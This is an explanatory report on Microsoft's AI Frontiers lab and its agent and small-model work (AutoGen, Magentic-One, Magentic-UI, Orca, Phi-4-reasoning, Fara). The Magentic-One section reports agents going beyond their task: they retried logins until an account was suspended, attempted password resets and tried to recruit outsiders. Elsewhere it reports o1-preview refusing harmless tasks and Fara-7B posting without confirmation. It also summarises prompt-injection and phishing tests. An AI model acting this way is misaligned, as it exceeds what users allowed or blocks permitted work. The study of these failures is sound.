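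Probably the strongest reason for the move is one that Microsoft does not seem to have given. Two parts of the company were working on much the same problem, building environments in which agents learn, and one of them had far more computing power. In the keynote, the speaker called reinforcement-learning environments "the really big thing" of the past year. In such an environment, an agent attempts tasks in a simulated workplace, software scores the results, and training makes the more successful actions more likely. That same month, Awadallah, Mozannar and their colleagues published *Fara-1.5*, a paper on learning environments for agents that use computers, which Microsoft Research listed on the lab's page.

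Other parts of the lab's work fitted Microsoft AI less well. Microsoft AI advertised that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on data with a clean commercial licence and with "zero distillation", meaning that it had not trained the model to imitate another. AI Frontiers had trained several of its small models on text generated by larger ones. Its staff knew this technique well, though they could presumably adapt.

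Concentration also leaves a company with fewer independent projects, such as the longer, riskier ones Kamar had counted on neighbouring groups to pursue. If everyone who trains models works in one division and follows one plan, a mistake in the plan is harder to notice because nobody has built an alternative.

### Is Microsoft AI against research?

Microsoft AI's hiring is evidence against Langford's charge that its leaders do not want research, if that charge is read broadly. In March 2026, about a week after the reorganisation, GeekWire reported that Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna were joining Suleyman's organisation while keeping their posts at the University of Washington. Farhadi had been Ai2's chief executive. Hajishirzi was a leader of its language-model project, OLMo, and Krishna had led Molmo, a family of models that work with more than text. Earlier that month, Hilf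 had said that Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier, where companies were spending billions.

A division hostile to all research probably wouldn't have hired these people, and they probably wouldn't have accepted. GeekWire later counted at least ten people who had joined from Ai2, including the core of the OLMo team. Ai2 was unusual in publishing its models' parameters together with the training data, code and tests, so outsiders could check how good its researchers were.

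The hires are weaker evidence against a narrower version of the charge. The Ai2 group was known for training models efficiently, and a Microsoft spokesperson said it was working on the team's core mission and on post-training. None of this required a new architecture or training objective, which Langford wanted to work on. The hires may even have made his group less necessary. By September Microsoft AI already had a team with a strong record of building models from scratch, so another pretraining codebase would have been less useful than a year earlier.

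Microsoft AI also said it was publishing a detailed technical report with the June models to explain how it had built them. Such a report can help other researchers, but it is weak evidence that the division is interested in unproven methods, because a division can document a finished model thoroughly without that interest.

The leaders' statements about research are mixed. Nadella supported it most explicitly, by mentioning breakthroughs. Suleyman told Fortune that he wanted a culture of "developing the absolute frontier", though the magazine added "of AI research" in brackets. In the keynote, Microsoft AI offered customers "disciplined, relentless engineering", which sounds more like the place Langford described.

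Farhadi's interview with GeekWire, about a week before the move, is harder to reconcile with a scaling-only philosophy. He expected companies to compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment, not just on building larger models. If a model could match another's quality at a fraction of the cost, he said, choosing it was "a no-brainer". He was also unimpressed by grand goals, and when asked about AGI he replied, "I don't understand what that means." Farhadi, who runs the team, did not come from Inflection, so Langford may be right about Suleyman and Simonyan but wrong about him.

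In the same interview, Farhadi said his team had a long list of things it should be doing but had postponed many of them to maintain a "laser focus" on its main mission. Langford's proposals may have been among those postponed, and a polite postponement would have looked to him much like a refusal.

However, Nadella, Suleyman and Farhadi all wanted cheaper models, which the New York researchers were offering. If Microsoft AI really wouldn't consider their methods, it was neglecting one of its own stated aims. The leaders may have thought the methods wouldn't work on large models, though they haven't said so. That would be a scientific disagreement rather than a dislike of research.

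The lab probably also gave up some openness. In July it still promised to publish its research and contribute to open-source software. Microsoft has not released its frontier models as open source. Farhadi calls himself "a big advocate of open source", but GeekWire saw no sign that this would change soon. Microsoft AI does let customers tune the parameters of some models, but that gives outside researchers much less than Ai2 did.

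### New leaders at Microsoft Research

In 2026, Igor Tsyganskiy, previously Microsoft's chief information security officer, replaced Peter Lee, the long-standing head of Microsoft Research. On 1 October, about a month after the lab's move, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee was leaving Microsoft.

Nobody involved has said that AI Frontiers was moved because Microsoft Research had a new head. A new head may have been more willing to give up a lab that a predecessor had set up, but Nadella's plan to build up Microsoft AI would have put pressure on the lab whoever was in charge. The timing is weak evidence, because senior people were changing jobs all over the company. Stiffler reported Lee's departure alongside that of Ryan Roslansky, one of the executives to whom Nadella had given the Copilot platform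 and office software only that March. Langford blames the leaders of Microsoft Research for failing to organise, but he names neither Lee nor Tsyganskiy.

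## Did the agent software work, and was it used? AutoGen, Magentic-One and Magentic-UI

Most of the lab worked on agents, and its best-known product was AutoGen, a free toolkit for building them. AutoGen had many users, and Microsoft later built its main agent framework partly from it. There is less evidence that the lab's designs were good, and what there is dates from 2023 to 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

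### How AutoGen works

An AutoGen program is a conversation among agents. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent broadly, as anything with a role that can send and receive messages. An agent can get its replies from a language model, a tool such as a code interpreter, a person, or a mixture of these. When a message arrives, the agent automatically runs a function to produce a reply and sends it back. The exchange continues until it meets a stopping condition the developer has set, such as a maximum number of replies.

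The simplest program has two agents. An assistant, which runs on a language model, writes code. A "user proxy" runs the code and sends back the output or error message, and the assistant tries again if necessary. In bigger groups, a manager agent repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects its message and sends it to the other agents.

In one of the paper's examples, the software answers a planner's questions about a coffee supply chain, such as what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2.

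1. The question goes to an agent called the Commander, which passes it to the Writer.
2. The Writer, which runs on a language model, writes code to work out the answer and sends it to the Commander.
3. The Commander sends the code to a third agent, the Safeguard, which checks whether it is safe to run.
4. If the Safeguard objects, the Commander returns the code to the Writer with an explanation, and the Writer tries again. Otherwise the Commander runs the code.
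5. The Writer puts the result into words (total costs would rise by 10.5%, say), and the Commander gives the planner the answer.

The core of this program took 100 lines of code in AutoGen, compared with more than 430 before. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the Safeguard needed to be a separate agent. They gave 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, to the full team and to a single agent that both wrote the code and checked it. They scored each by

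F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged programs that really were unsafe and R is the share of unsafe programs that the system flagged. Using separate agents raised the score by 35% with GPT-3.5 but by only 8% with GPT-4.

The stronger model therefore depended less on the division of labour. Two models are limited evidence, but this is what one would expect if AutoGen partly made up for the weaknesses of 2023 models. Another of the paper's experiments, on simulated household tasks, fits the same explanation. The agents tended to get stuck repeating a mistake, so the researchers added an agent that supplied common-sense reminders at those moments, such as that you have to find an object before you can examine it. Performance rose by 15% on average, though a better model might not need the reminders.

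### Whose work it was

Langford gives AutoGen as an example of the lab's work, but the paper on its first version appeared in August 2023, two months before Microsoft Research founded AI Frontiers. Researchers from Microsoft Research and three universities wrote the paper. Qingyun Wu, the first author, was at Penn State, and Chi Wang, the corresponding author, was at Microsoft Research. Wang (2024) told a Microsoft forum in *What's new in AutoGen?* that the team developed AutoGen inside FLAML, an older open-source project, and gave it its own repository in October 2023.

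By the time of that talk in March 2024, Wang belonged to AI Frontiers. Three more of the paper's authors, Bansal, Awadallah and Eric Zhu, also appear on the lab's later papers. The original paper's acknowledgements list Kamar, Amershi, Hosn and Langford for discussions and feedback. The people who formed the lab were therefore close to AutoGen from the start, and the lab maintained it during its fastest growth, although AutoGen did not originate there.

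The 2024 redesign was also not the lab's work alone. Users of the first version had struggled to build large applications, which Microsoft's *AutoGen* project page attributes to limited debugging tools and poor support for workflows that change as they run. According to Microsoft's FAQ for the project, several of the company's teams worked together on a fix, in private until October 2024. The result was version 0.4, a complete rewrite, which Visual Studio Magazine covered in *Microsoft Revamps Fledgling AutoGen Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2025).

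In the old version, an agent sent a message and the program waited for the reply, whereas agents in the new version post messages and handle incoming ones as they arrive. Several agents can therefore work at once, and they can run on different machines and be written in different programming languages. Developers can also trace the messages to find out what went wrong. However, programs written for the old version did not run on the new one.

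### Magentic-One

Magentic-One was much more clearly the lab's own work than AutoGen was. AutoGen is a kit for building agents, and its users have to decide which agents to build and how they should cooperate. In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used it to build one team of agents for general work on the web and with files.

The lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs a WebSurfer, which operates a browser; a FileSurfer, which reads documents; a Coder, which writes programs; and a ComputerTerminal, which runs them. All except the terminal use a language model. One test question is which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The Orchestrator would first write a "task ledger" listing the facts it has, the facts to look up (the birthplaces and their coordinates), the facts to work out (which are westernmost and easternmost) and some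 educated guesses. It would then add a plan that assigns steps to agents.

After that it fills in a second record, the "progress ledger", before each step, by answering five questions:

- Is the task finished?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is looping or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator stops, analyzes what went wrong, revises its record of the facts and its plan, clears the other agents' memories and starts again. Without such a check, an agent that has misread a page can keep clicking the same wrong button.

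The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the stronger version, the Coder and the Orchestrator's planning used o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Fourney and colleagues tested the system between August and October 2024. The rival scores below were the best on the public leaderboards on 21 October 2024.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Magentic-One | Best rival | GPT-4 by itself | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
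| GAIA | Questions that need browsing, files or code | 38.0% | 40.5% | 6.7% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming searches of real websites | 27.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% | No figure |
| WebArena | Chores on imitation websites | 32.8% | 57.1% | 14.9% | 78.2% |

The WebArena score is for GPT-4o alone, because o1-preview refused many of the tasks, including harmless ones such as creating a group with three named members.

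Fourney and colleagues called the GAIA and AssistantBench results statistically comparable to the best. That was a fairly easy standard to meet. The GAIA test set has 300 questions, so the margin of error on a score of 38% is

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 300) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

and a rival would have needed about 46% to be significantly better. On WebArena, two systems were significantly better. A more impressive result is that the same team, with almost no changes, did respectably on all three benchmarks, when none of the specialised rivals had results on more than one.

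WebArena has no hidden test questions, so developers can tune a system to the same tasks it will be scored on. Others may have ignored this problem, but the Magentic-One researchers set aside 390 of the 812 tasks in advance and ran those only once. Magentic-One scored 35.1% on the tasks they had used for debugging and 30.5% on the others. They took this as a sign of mild overfitting, though a gap of that size could easily be chance.

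By July 2025 the top GAIA score had reached 80%, twice the best score of nine months earlier, while the top AssistantBench score had risen only slightly, to 28.3%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the top scores in 2026 are presumably higher. Magentic-One's results show what a good team of agents could do with the models of 2024.

### Did the design make the difference?

To find out which parts mattered, Fourney and colleagues removed them one at a time and reran the GAIA validation questions with GPT-4o. When they replaced the Orchestrator with a simple mechanism that only chose the next speaker, performance fell by 31%. Removing a specialist cost between 21% and 39%, with the FileSurfer the greatest loss. (These must be relative falls, since the full system solved only about a third of the tasks.)

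The first result is decent evidence that planning and tracking progress help, but the simple mechanism also lacked explicit instructions to the other agents, so the test can't separate the effects. The second is less informative than it looks, because a system that loses its only means of reading files will do worse on questions about files, whether or not the file reader is a separate agent. Sometimes the remaining agents worked around the loss. For example, without the agents for writing and running code, the FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output.

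Fourney and colleagues believed that the multi-agent design was a main reason for the system's performance, but they did not test it against a single agent with all the same tools and ledgers. They left that comparison to future research. They also argued that the design lets a developer add, remove or replace one agent without rewriting the rest. That seems right, and it may have been enough reason to choose the design, since the group wanted other people to build on its work.

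The system was also slow and expensive. A task could take dozens of model calls, tens of minutes and several dollars. Fourney and colleagues suggested using small models for routine steps such as deciding where to click. The lab later tried roughly this with Fara, its small computer-use model.

When a configuration mistake stopped the agents from logging in to a test website, they kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. In a few cases they tried to recruit people to help, by posting on social media, emailing a textbook's authors and, once, drafting a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them.

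### Magentic-UI

In 2025 the lab released Magentic-UI, a version of the system that gives the user more control. It keeps the Orchestrator and most of its team but adds the user as another member, to whom the Orchestrator can assign steps (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025).

The Orchestrator first shows the user a plan, written as a plain-language list of steps. The user can edit it directly or ask for changes, and work starts only when the user accepts it. During the task the user can pause the agents or take over the browser, for example to type a card number, and then hand it back. The Orchestrator can also ask the user for help, but its instructions are to try the other agents first.

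A component called the action guard handles approvals. Developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Scrolling goes ahead automatically, and uploading a file always needs the user's approval. Clicking a button is "possibly" irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. This spares users from approving every click, but it means that the protection against an unwanted purchase usually depends on a model's judgement.

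Magentic-UI did about as well as Magentic-One when it worked without human help. Mozannar and colleagues then tested the value of human help on 162 GAIA questions, using a second language model to simulate the user.

| Set-up | Questions solved |
| --- | --- |
| No user | 30.3% |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% |
| Simulated user with the same model and notes on the solution | 51.9% |

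The best result was a gain of about 22 percentage points, with the agents asking the simulated user a question in only 10% of tasks. However, the simulated user also gave the final answer in the 18% of tasks where Magentic-UI failed to give one. It had a human-written plan for solving each problem, which often contained the answer, so a good part of the gain could have come from those tasks. The researchers had tuned the simulated user's instructions to stop it giving answers away, and found leaks in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI answered for itself. The experiment supports the idea that a knowledgeable person can help an agent complete tasks it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much help that takes.

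The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium passes. The participants gave it 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine found it easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently, and eight complained that it was slow. They liked editing the plan, often to add preferences the agents could not have inferred. They wanted the system to request approval for payments, but mostly not for adding items to a basket.

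Some participants did not check the agents' work carefully. One noticed that the agents were taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that one of six recipes was missing and thought five were probably enough. These were small matters, and people may be stricter about their own money. But the safety of a system that relies on human oversight depends on how attentive its users are, and the participants most liked the idea of leaving it to run in the background.

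To test security, the team wrote 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for agents. Magentic-UI withstood them in its default configuration, but the set is small and the same team built the defences.

### The split and the merger

AutoGen's community split while Microsoft was still redesigning the software, as Saplin describes in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*. In September 2024 some of the creators made their own copy of the code, and on 11 November they relaunched it as AG2. Its leaders were Wu and Wang, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, according to Forward Future's *Agents in Action*. They kept control of the project's chat server and the package names "autogen" and "pyautogen", so a developer who typed the obvious installation command got AG2's software instead of Microsoft's.

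The two sides disagreed about who was continuing the original project. AG2's *Beyond AutoGen* describes AG2 as the continuation of AutoGen under its original creators. Bansal, the 2023 paper's second author, objected in a comment under Saplin's article that only some of the creators had left, including just one full-time Microsoft employee. Both accounts seem fair, since the first author and the corresponding author went with AG2 and most of the Microsoft team stayed.

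Another commenter, Marc Sweet, one of the architects of version 0.4, wrote that Microsoft was increasing its investment in AutoGen and would not leave it to the community. That remained true for about a year. On 1 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced Microsoft Agent Framework, which combined AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its more conservative toolkit for adding AI to business software. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, Zhu, by then AutoGen's maintainer, promised continued critical bug fixes and security patches for AutoGen but said it would get no significant new features.

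Struk and Henry (2026) announced a release candidate of Agent Framework in February 2026, and version 1.0 followed in early April, according to jasonmoon-dev's *Microsoft Agent Framework 1.0* (2026). The front page of Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository now describes the project as "community managed going forward" and directs new users to Agent Framework, which Microsoft promises to support long term.

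None of this resulted from the move into Microsoft AI, which came 11 months after Microsoft stopped adding features. By July 2026 Microsoft Research was already listing AutoGen, Magentic-One and Magentic-UI as the lab's "past work". Dobler asked what the restructuring means for companies that build with AutoGen, but those companies had good reason to switch long before it.

Agent Framework uses a fair amount of the lab's work. Its interface for a single agent is almost identical to AutoGen's, and one of its five ready-made ways of organising agents is "Magentic orchestration", in which a manager agent builds and revises a task ledger. It also lets developers require human approval for particular tools. This resembles Magentic-UI's action guard, but the idea is common and may have come from elsewhere. Most of the features that large companies insist on, such as monitoring and connections to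 their existing systems, came from Semantic Kernel.

### How much people used it

The figure that people quote most often is AutoGen's number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code.

| Date | AutoGen's stars | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 25,963 | Ecosyste.ms |
| October 2025 | 50,400 | Microsoft |
| July 2026 | 60,020 | Atlan's *What Is AutoGen* |

GitHub stars are a poor measure of use, because starring a project only bookmarks it. AutoGen gained nearly 10,000 stars after Microsoft stopped developing it, and in July 2026 it had almost five times as many as Agent Framework, the product Microsoft was telling people to use instead. The 559 people who contributed to AutoGen by October 2025 are better evidence of use, because contributing takes some work.

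There is also direct evidence that companies used AutoGen, though most of it comes from Microsoft. Wang's talk in March 2024 included a recorded testimonial from the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose data scientists were using AutoGen to develop their own framework and adapting it to their industry's strict requirements. Sweet wrote in late 2024 that several Microsoft products ran on AutoGen, and Zhu also mentioned production systems, but neither named any. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* described AutoGen as the backbone of many enterprise projects.

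When Microsoft launched Agent Framework, it named customers that were already trying it. The accounting firm KPMG was building a system to automate audit testing, Commerzbank was piloting customer support, and a BMW manager said the framework had cut the analysis of test-vehicle data from days to minutes. These are marketing quotations, and in several of them customers praise governance, monitoring or durability, which AutoGen mostly lacked. The lab's ideas did reach a product that large companies were trying, but the quotations don't show that the companies chose it for those ideas.

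### What this means for Langford's complaint

AutoGen's history shows that some work from AI Frontiers could reach users. This is consistent with Langford's complaint that his research had no path to real use, because he was writing about his own methods and a few weeks in one division.

It also weakens his forecast that his prospects would be even worse at Microsoft Research. AutoGen and Magentic-One reached a Microsoft product through the company's developer tools teams while the lab was still part of Microsoft Research, and Microsoft AI had no obvious part in it.

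A new training method may not be able to follow AutoGen's path to a supported product. AutoGen had tens of thousands of interested developers by the time Microsoft had to decide whether to build one, and an optimizer could hardly attract that many. Even with that following, two and a half years passed between the first paper and version 1.0 of Agent Framework.

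## Small models trained on data written by other models: Orca, AgentInstruct, Phi and Fara

Magentic-One was slow and expensive to run. The lab also tried to build skills like Magentic-One's into models small enough to run cheaply, or even on the user's own computer. In its basic method, which hardly changed over the years, a strong model (the teacher) writes or checks training examples, and a much smaller model (the student) learns from them.

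This worked, at least for skills the researchers had chosen in advance. But it doesn't quite support Langford's objection to scaling, since the small models were good partly because they learned from a large model that someone else had paid to train.

### Learning from a teacher

The student learns to predict tokens as in pretraining, except that it is given a prompt and only the tokens in the teacher's answer count towards its error. This method, called distillation, requires the teacher's text but not its parameters. Microsoft AI advertised that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation. Researchers can discard bad answers before training, and much of the lab's effort went into choosing prompts and filtering answers.

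The Orca models came first. To make training data, developers usually took an existing list of prompts and had a model such as GPT-4 answer them, according to *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024). The Orca researchers also asked the larger model for explanations and step-by-step working, because a small model can learn more from these than from the answers alone. Orca 2 appeared in November 2023, a month after Microsoft Research founded the lab, so this work, like AutoGen, must have begun before the lab existed.

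### AgentInstruct

A list of prompts eventually runs out, and a student model trained on prompts that resemble a benchmark may learn the benchmark instead of the skill it tests. Mitra and colleagues therefore had agents write the prompts as well, starting from ordinary web articles, textbook chapters and program code.

One of their examples starts with a web article about uric acid. An agent first rewrites it as a short argument that high uric acid may increase the risk of heart disease. Other agents could have turned it into a debate, a meeting transcript or a poem. A second group of agents then writes questions about the new passage, using a list of 43 question types. Here the question is which of five statements most strengthens the argument, and the best answer is that many heart patients have high uric acid.

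Then a "suggester" proposes ways to make the question harder, and an "editor" carries them out. Here the editor adds a tempting wrong option, a study that links uric acid to other risk factors, such as diabetes, without showing that uric acid causes anything. These agents can also change a passage so that the question no longer has an answer, which is useful practice for a model that would otherwise answer anyway.

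Mitra and colleagues built pipelines like this for 17 skills, including coding, creative writing and using software tools, and produced about 22 million pairs of prompts and answers. They added 3.8 million older pairs from the Orca projects and public collections. They then trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, on the combined set and called the result Orca-3. Training took about 200 hours on 152 processors.

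They also trained a model, Orca-2.5, on the older pairs alone, which helps show what the new data added. The baseline is Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Mistral's version | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGIEval (school and law exams) | 40.5 | 42.7 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (simple maths problems) | 54.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 58.6 | 60.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
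| GPQA (hard science questions) | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 79.3 |

Mitra and colleagues reported a 54% improvement on GSM8K over Mistral's version, a gain of 29 points. Orca-2.5 had already made about 20 of those points, so AgentInstruct added only the last nine. On AGIEval, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came with the new data. The data did little to improve scores on GPQA or IFEval.

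Orca-3 probably isn't better than its teacher, GPT-4, on MMLU, despite scoring higher. OpenAI had reported about 86% for GPT-4 on that test, so the lower figure from Mitra and colleagues probably reflects how they posed the questions or read the answers. They also found that Orca-3 invented facts in 21% of its summaries, compared with 31% for Mistral's version. GPT-4 was the judge as well as the teacher, which may have favoured Orca-3 if it wrote like GPT-4.

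These results are from 2024, and small models have improved a lot since. A more lasting weakness of the method, which Mitra and colleagues acknowledged, was that people still had to design a pipeline for each skill by hand.

### Phi-4-reasoning

In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini as a teacher to improve the reasoning of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Phi-4 was already good at mathematics but, unlike o3-mini, had not learned to write out long chains of working before answering.

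Abdin and colleagues looked for "teachable" prompts at the edge of Phi-4's ability, because prompts it could already answer would teach it little. When nobody had checked a prompt's answer, they treated a strong model's most common answer as correct and measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4, agreed with it. They kept the prompts on which the weaker model had clear room to improve. They also used other models to estimate how many steps of reasoning a prompt needed, so that they could favour reasoning over recall. The final set had more than 1.4 million prompts, each with o3-mini's working and answer.

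They also had models rewrite some problems so that software could check the answers, and their published example shows how this can go wrong. The original problem was to prove that a triangle ABC is isosceles, given some facts about the perimeters of smaller triangles inside it. In the rewritten version, AB is 13, BC is 10, and the task is to find AC. But the original facts require AB and BC to be equal, so no such triangle exists. One bad problem in 1.4 million would do no harm, but it is a little worrying that this one reached the published report.

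A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, had a short extra stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and each answer receives a reward R that depends mainly on whether the final result is right. The training rule then computes

A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two right answers earn 1 and six wrong ones earn −0.5, A is about 1.7 for the right answers and −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight earn the same reward, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, which is another reason to choose problems of the right difficulty.

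The reward also depends on the length of the response. The reward for a right answer shrinks once the response passes 25,600 tokens, and the penalty for a wrong answer is twice as large if the model stops almost immediately as it is after a few thousand tokens. This encourages the model to keep working on problems it would otherwise get wrong. The best version needed only 90 training steps and about 6,000 problems.

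| Model | Parameters | AIME 2025 (maths contest) | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 63.1% | 76.6% | 67.1% | 53.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 78.0% | 81.9% | 69.3% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 70 billion | 51.5% | 63.4% | 66.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 70.4% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 65.9% |
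| o3-mini, the teacher | Not public | 82.5% | 74.6% | 77.7% | 68.8% |

Reinforcement learning, which used no programming problems, raised the model's AIME score by 15 points but did not improve its programming. It also made the model's answers about 1.5 times as long, so part of the gain came from using more computing power on each question.

In mathematics, the better Phi model roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 48 times as many parameters (though DeepSeek-R1 uses only some of them on each token), but it was well behind in programming. The comparison on AIME, a mathematics contest, is more trustworthy than most because the contest took place after the researchers had finalized their training data, and because they ran the 30 questions 50 times. They found that a single run could be very misleading. The scores of a smaller DeepSeek model, with 70 billion parameters, varied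 from 30% to 70% from run to run.

These scores were impressive in April 2025, though Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 did far better on the same contest in June 2026.

### Whose work was Phi?

Microsoft Research lists Phi among the lab's past work, and its job postings name Phi and Orca as the lab's models. This seems to overstate the lab's role in Phi, since Bubeck oversaw Microsoft's small language models from another part of the company until October 2024. There seems to be no public account of which teams built which Phi models.

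The Phi-4-reasoning report has 23 authors. Eleven had worked on Phi-3 with Bubeck, and five, including Awadallah and Arindam Mitra, had worked on Orca or AgentInstruct. None of the 23 is listed as an author on the 2025 report on Phi-4-mini, a smaller model in the family.

The Phi and Orca teams probably built Phi-4-reasoning together, while other teams built much of the rest of the Phi family. The lab contributed most clearly to post-training, where its experience with teacher models was most useful. Microsoft continued this line with a larger model, described in the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026).

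### Fara-7B: inventing and checking the tasks

Fara, a computer-use model, was more clearly the lab's own work. Training such a model requires records of where people clicked and why, but the internet, though full of text, has hardly any. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to produce such records without human demonstrators.

A model wrote about 28% of the tasks by starting from a web page of a known type. Given a cinema site's page for the film *Wicked: For Good*, it might write a task about booking two tickets at a particular cinema in New York. The model needed strict rules, because without them up to 29% of the tasks it proposed, such as making a phone call, were impossible or uncheckable. For another 67%, an agent explored a random website and revised the task as it discovered what the site allowed. The rest were variations on existing tasks.

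A modified version of Magentic-One then attempted the tasks, with the Orchestrator directing the WebSurfer. It often failed. At first, only 3% of its attempts to book flights passed the checks. This rose to 11% when the researchers used Browserbase, a commercial service that hosts browsers.

Three checkers, all language models with different instructions, judged the results. The first compared the actions and the final answer with the task. The second wrote a marking scheme and required a score of at least 80%. The third looked at the most relevant screenshots to catch details the agent had made up, such as a calorie count that never appeared on the page. The checkers agreed with human judges 83% of the time but passed about one in six of the attempts that people considered failures, so the student must have learned from some bad examples.

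The final set had 145,603 attempts and cost about $1 per attempt, or roughly $150,000 in total. Collecting such data from people would have been very expensive. But most of the examples were easy, with an average of seven steps. Filling a basket with several items took about 50 steps, and only 1,700 examples of that kind remained in the set.

### How Fara-7B works and where it stops

Awadallah and colleagues made Fara-7B by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can read images, on this data. At each step, Fara-7B receives the user's request, a record of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the three latest screenshots. It writes a short thought and then one action, such as typing text or clicking a point on the screen.

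The teacher's task was easier because it could also consult the page's accessibility tree, a list of buttons and fields that websites provide for screen readers. In the training data, the researchers replaced each button's label with the coordinates of its centre, so the student had to learn to find buttons by sight. That skill is useful because many sites maintain the list badly. Fara-7B works alone, without an Orchestrator, and can run inside Magentic-UI.

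Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara to stop at "critical points", where continuing would use personal information, send a message on the user's behalf or do something hard to reverse. For example, it might find a flight but leave the purchase to the user. It stopped in time in 19 of 23 tests on imitation websites. Two of the other four cases only involved marking an email as read, and in another it liked a post because the user had asked it to. In the last, it published a post without confirmation, which the training was meant to prevent.

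| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench | Cost per WebVoyager task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 26.2% | 38.4% | $0.025 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a rival of the same size | 66.4% | 31.3% | 11.6% | 19.5% | $0.082 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 70.9% | 42.9% | 24.7% | 25.7% | $0.913 |
| GPT-5 with the accessibility tree | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% | 60.4% | $0.316 |

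All four benchmarks use live websites. The lab made WebTailBench itself, to cover neglected tasks such as applying for jobs.

Dividing an agent's average cost per attempt by its success rate gives the cost per completed task, which accounts for failed attempts. On WebVoyager, this was about 3 cents with Fara-7B and 35 cents with GPT-5. On the harder WebTailBench, it was about 18 cents and 99 cents, which narrowed Fara-7B's advantage from a factor of about ten to five or six. These figures don't include the time a user loses when the agent fails.

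The success rates are probably too high. When Browserbase had people check the WebVoyager results, Fara-7B's score fell to 62%. The other models' scores fell too, so the automatic judge seems to have scored all the models too high.

Fara-7B refused 94% of the harmful requests in AgentHarm-Chat, a public test, and 82% of the 111 in the lab's own test. OpenAI's model refused 85% and 69%. Awadallah and colleagues said they had trained Fara-7B on requests similar to those in their own test, so the public test is better evidence. They also tried 13 attacks, such as fake pop-ups and phishing. Fara-7B avoided harm in nine, and the browser's security restrictions stopped it in the other four.

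### What changed in Fara-1.5

The lab released the next version, Fara1.5, on 21 May 2026, together with MagenticLite, a successor to Magentic-UI designed for small models, according to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026). *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of the models, which have 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

Awadallah and colleagues replaced Magentic-One, the team of agents they had used as the teacher, with a single agent running on GPT-5.4. They wanted to benefit from each new OpenAI model without redesigning the coordination around it. Success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 67% to 83%, but since the model changed along with the design, this doesn't prove that one agent is better than several. The result fits earlier evidence from AutoGen that division of labour is less necessary with stronger models.

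They also built six imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding agent wrote each site from recordings of people using a real one, and people then reviewed it, usually three to five times. On these sites an agent can practise sending emails or making bookings without bothering anyone. Checking is also better, because software can compare the site's database before and after an attempt and list exactly what changed.

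This allowed Fara-1.5 to handle consent differently. Fara-7B had no training on what to do beyond a critical point, whereas Fara-1.5 asks the user for any missing details and for permission, then finishes the task. If the user has already said "Submit when complete", it goes ahead.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench, revised | New tasks on the six imitation sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
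| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% | No figure |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% | 71.8% |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% | No figure |
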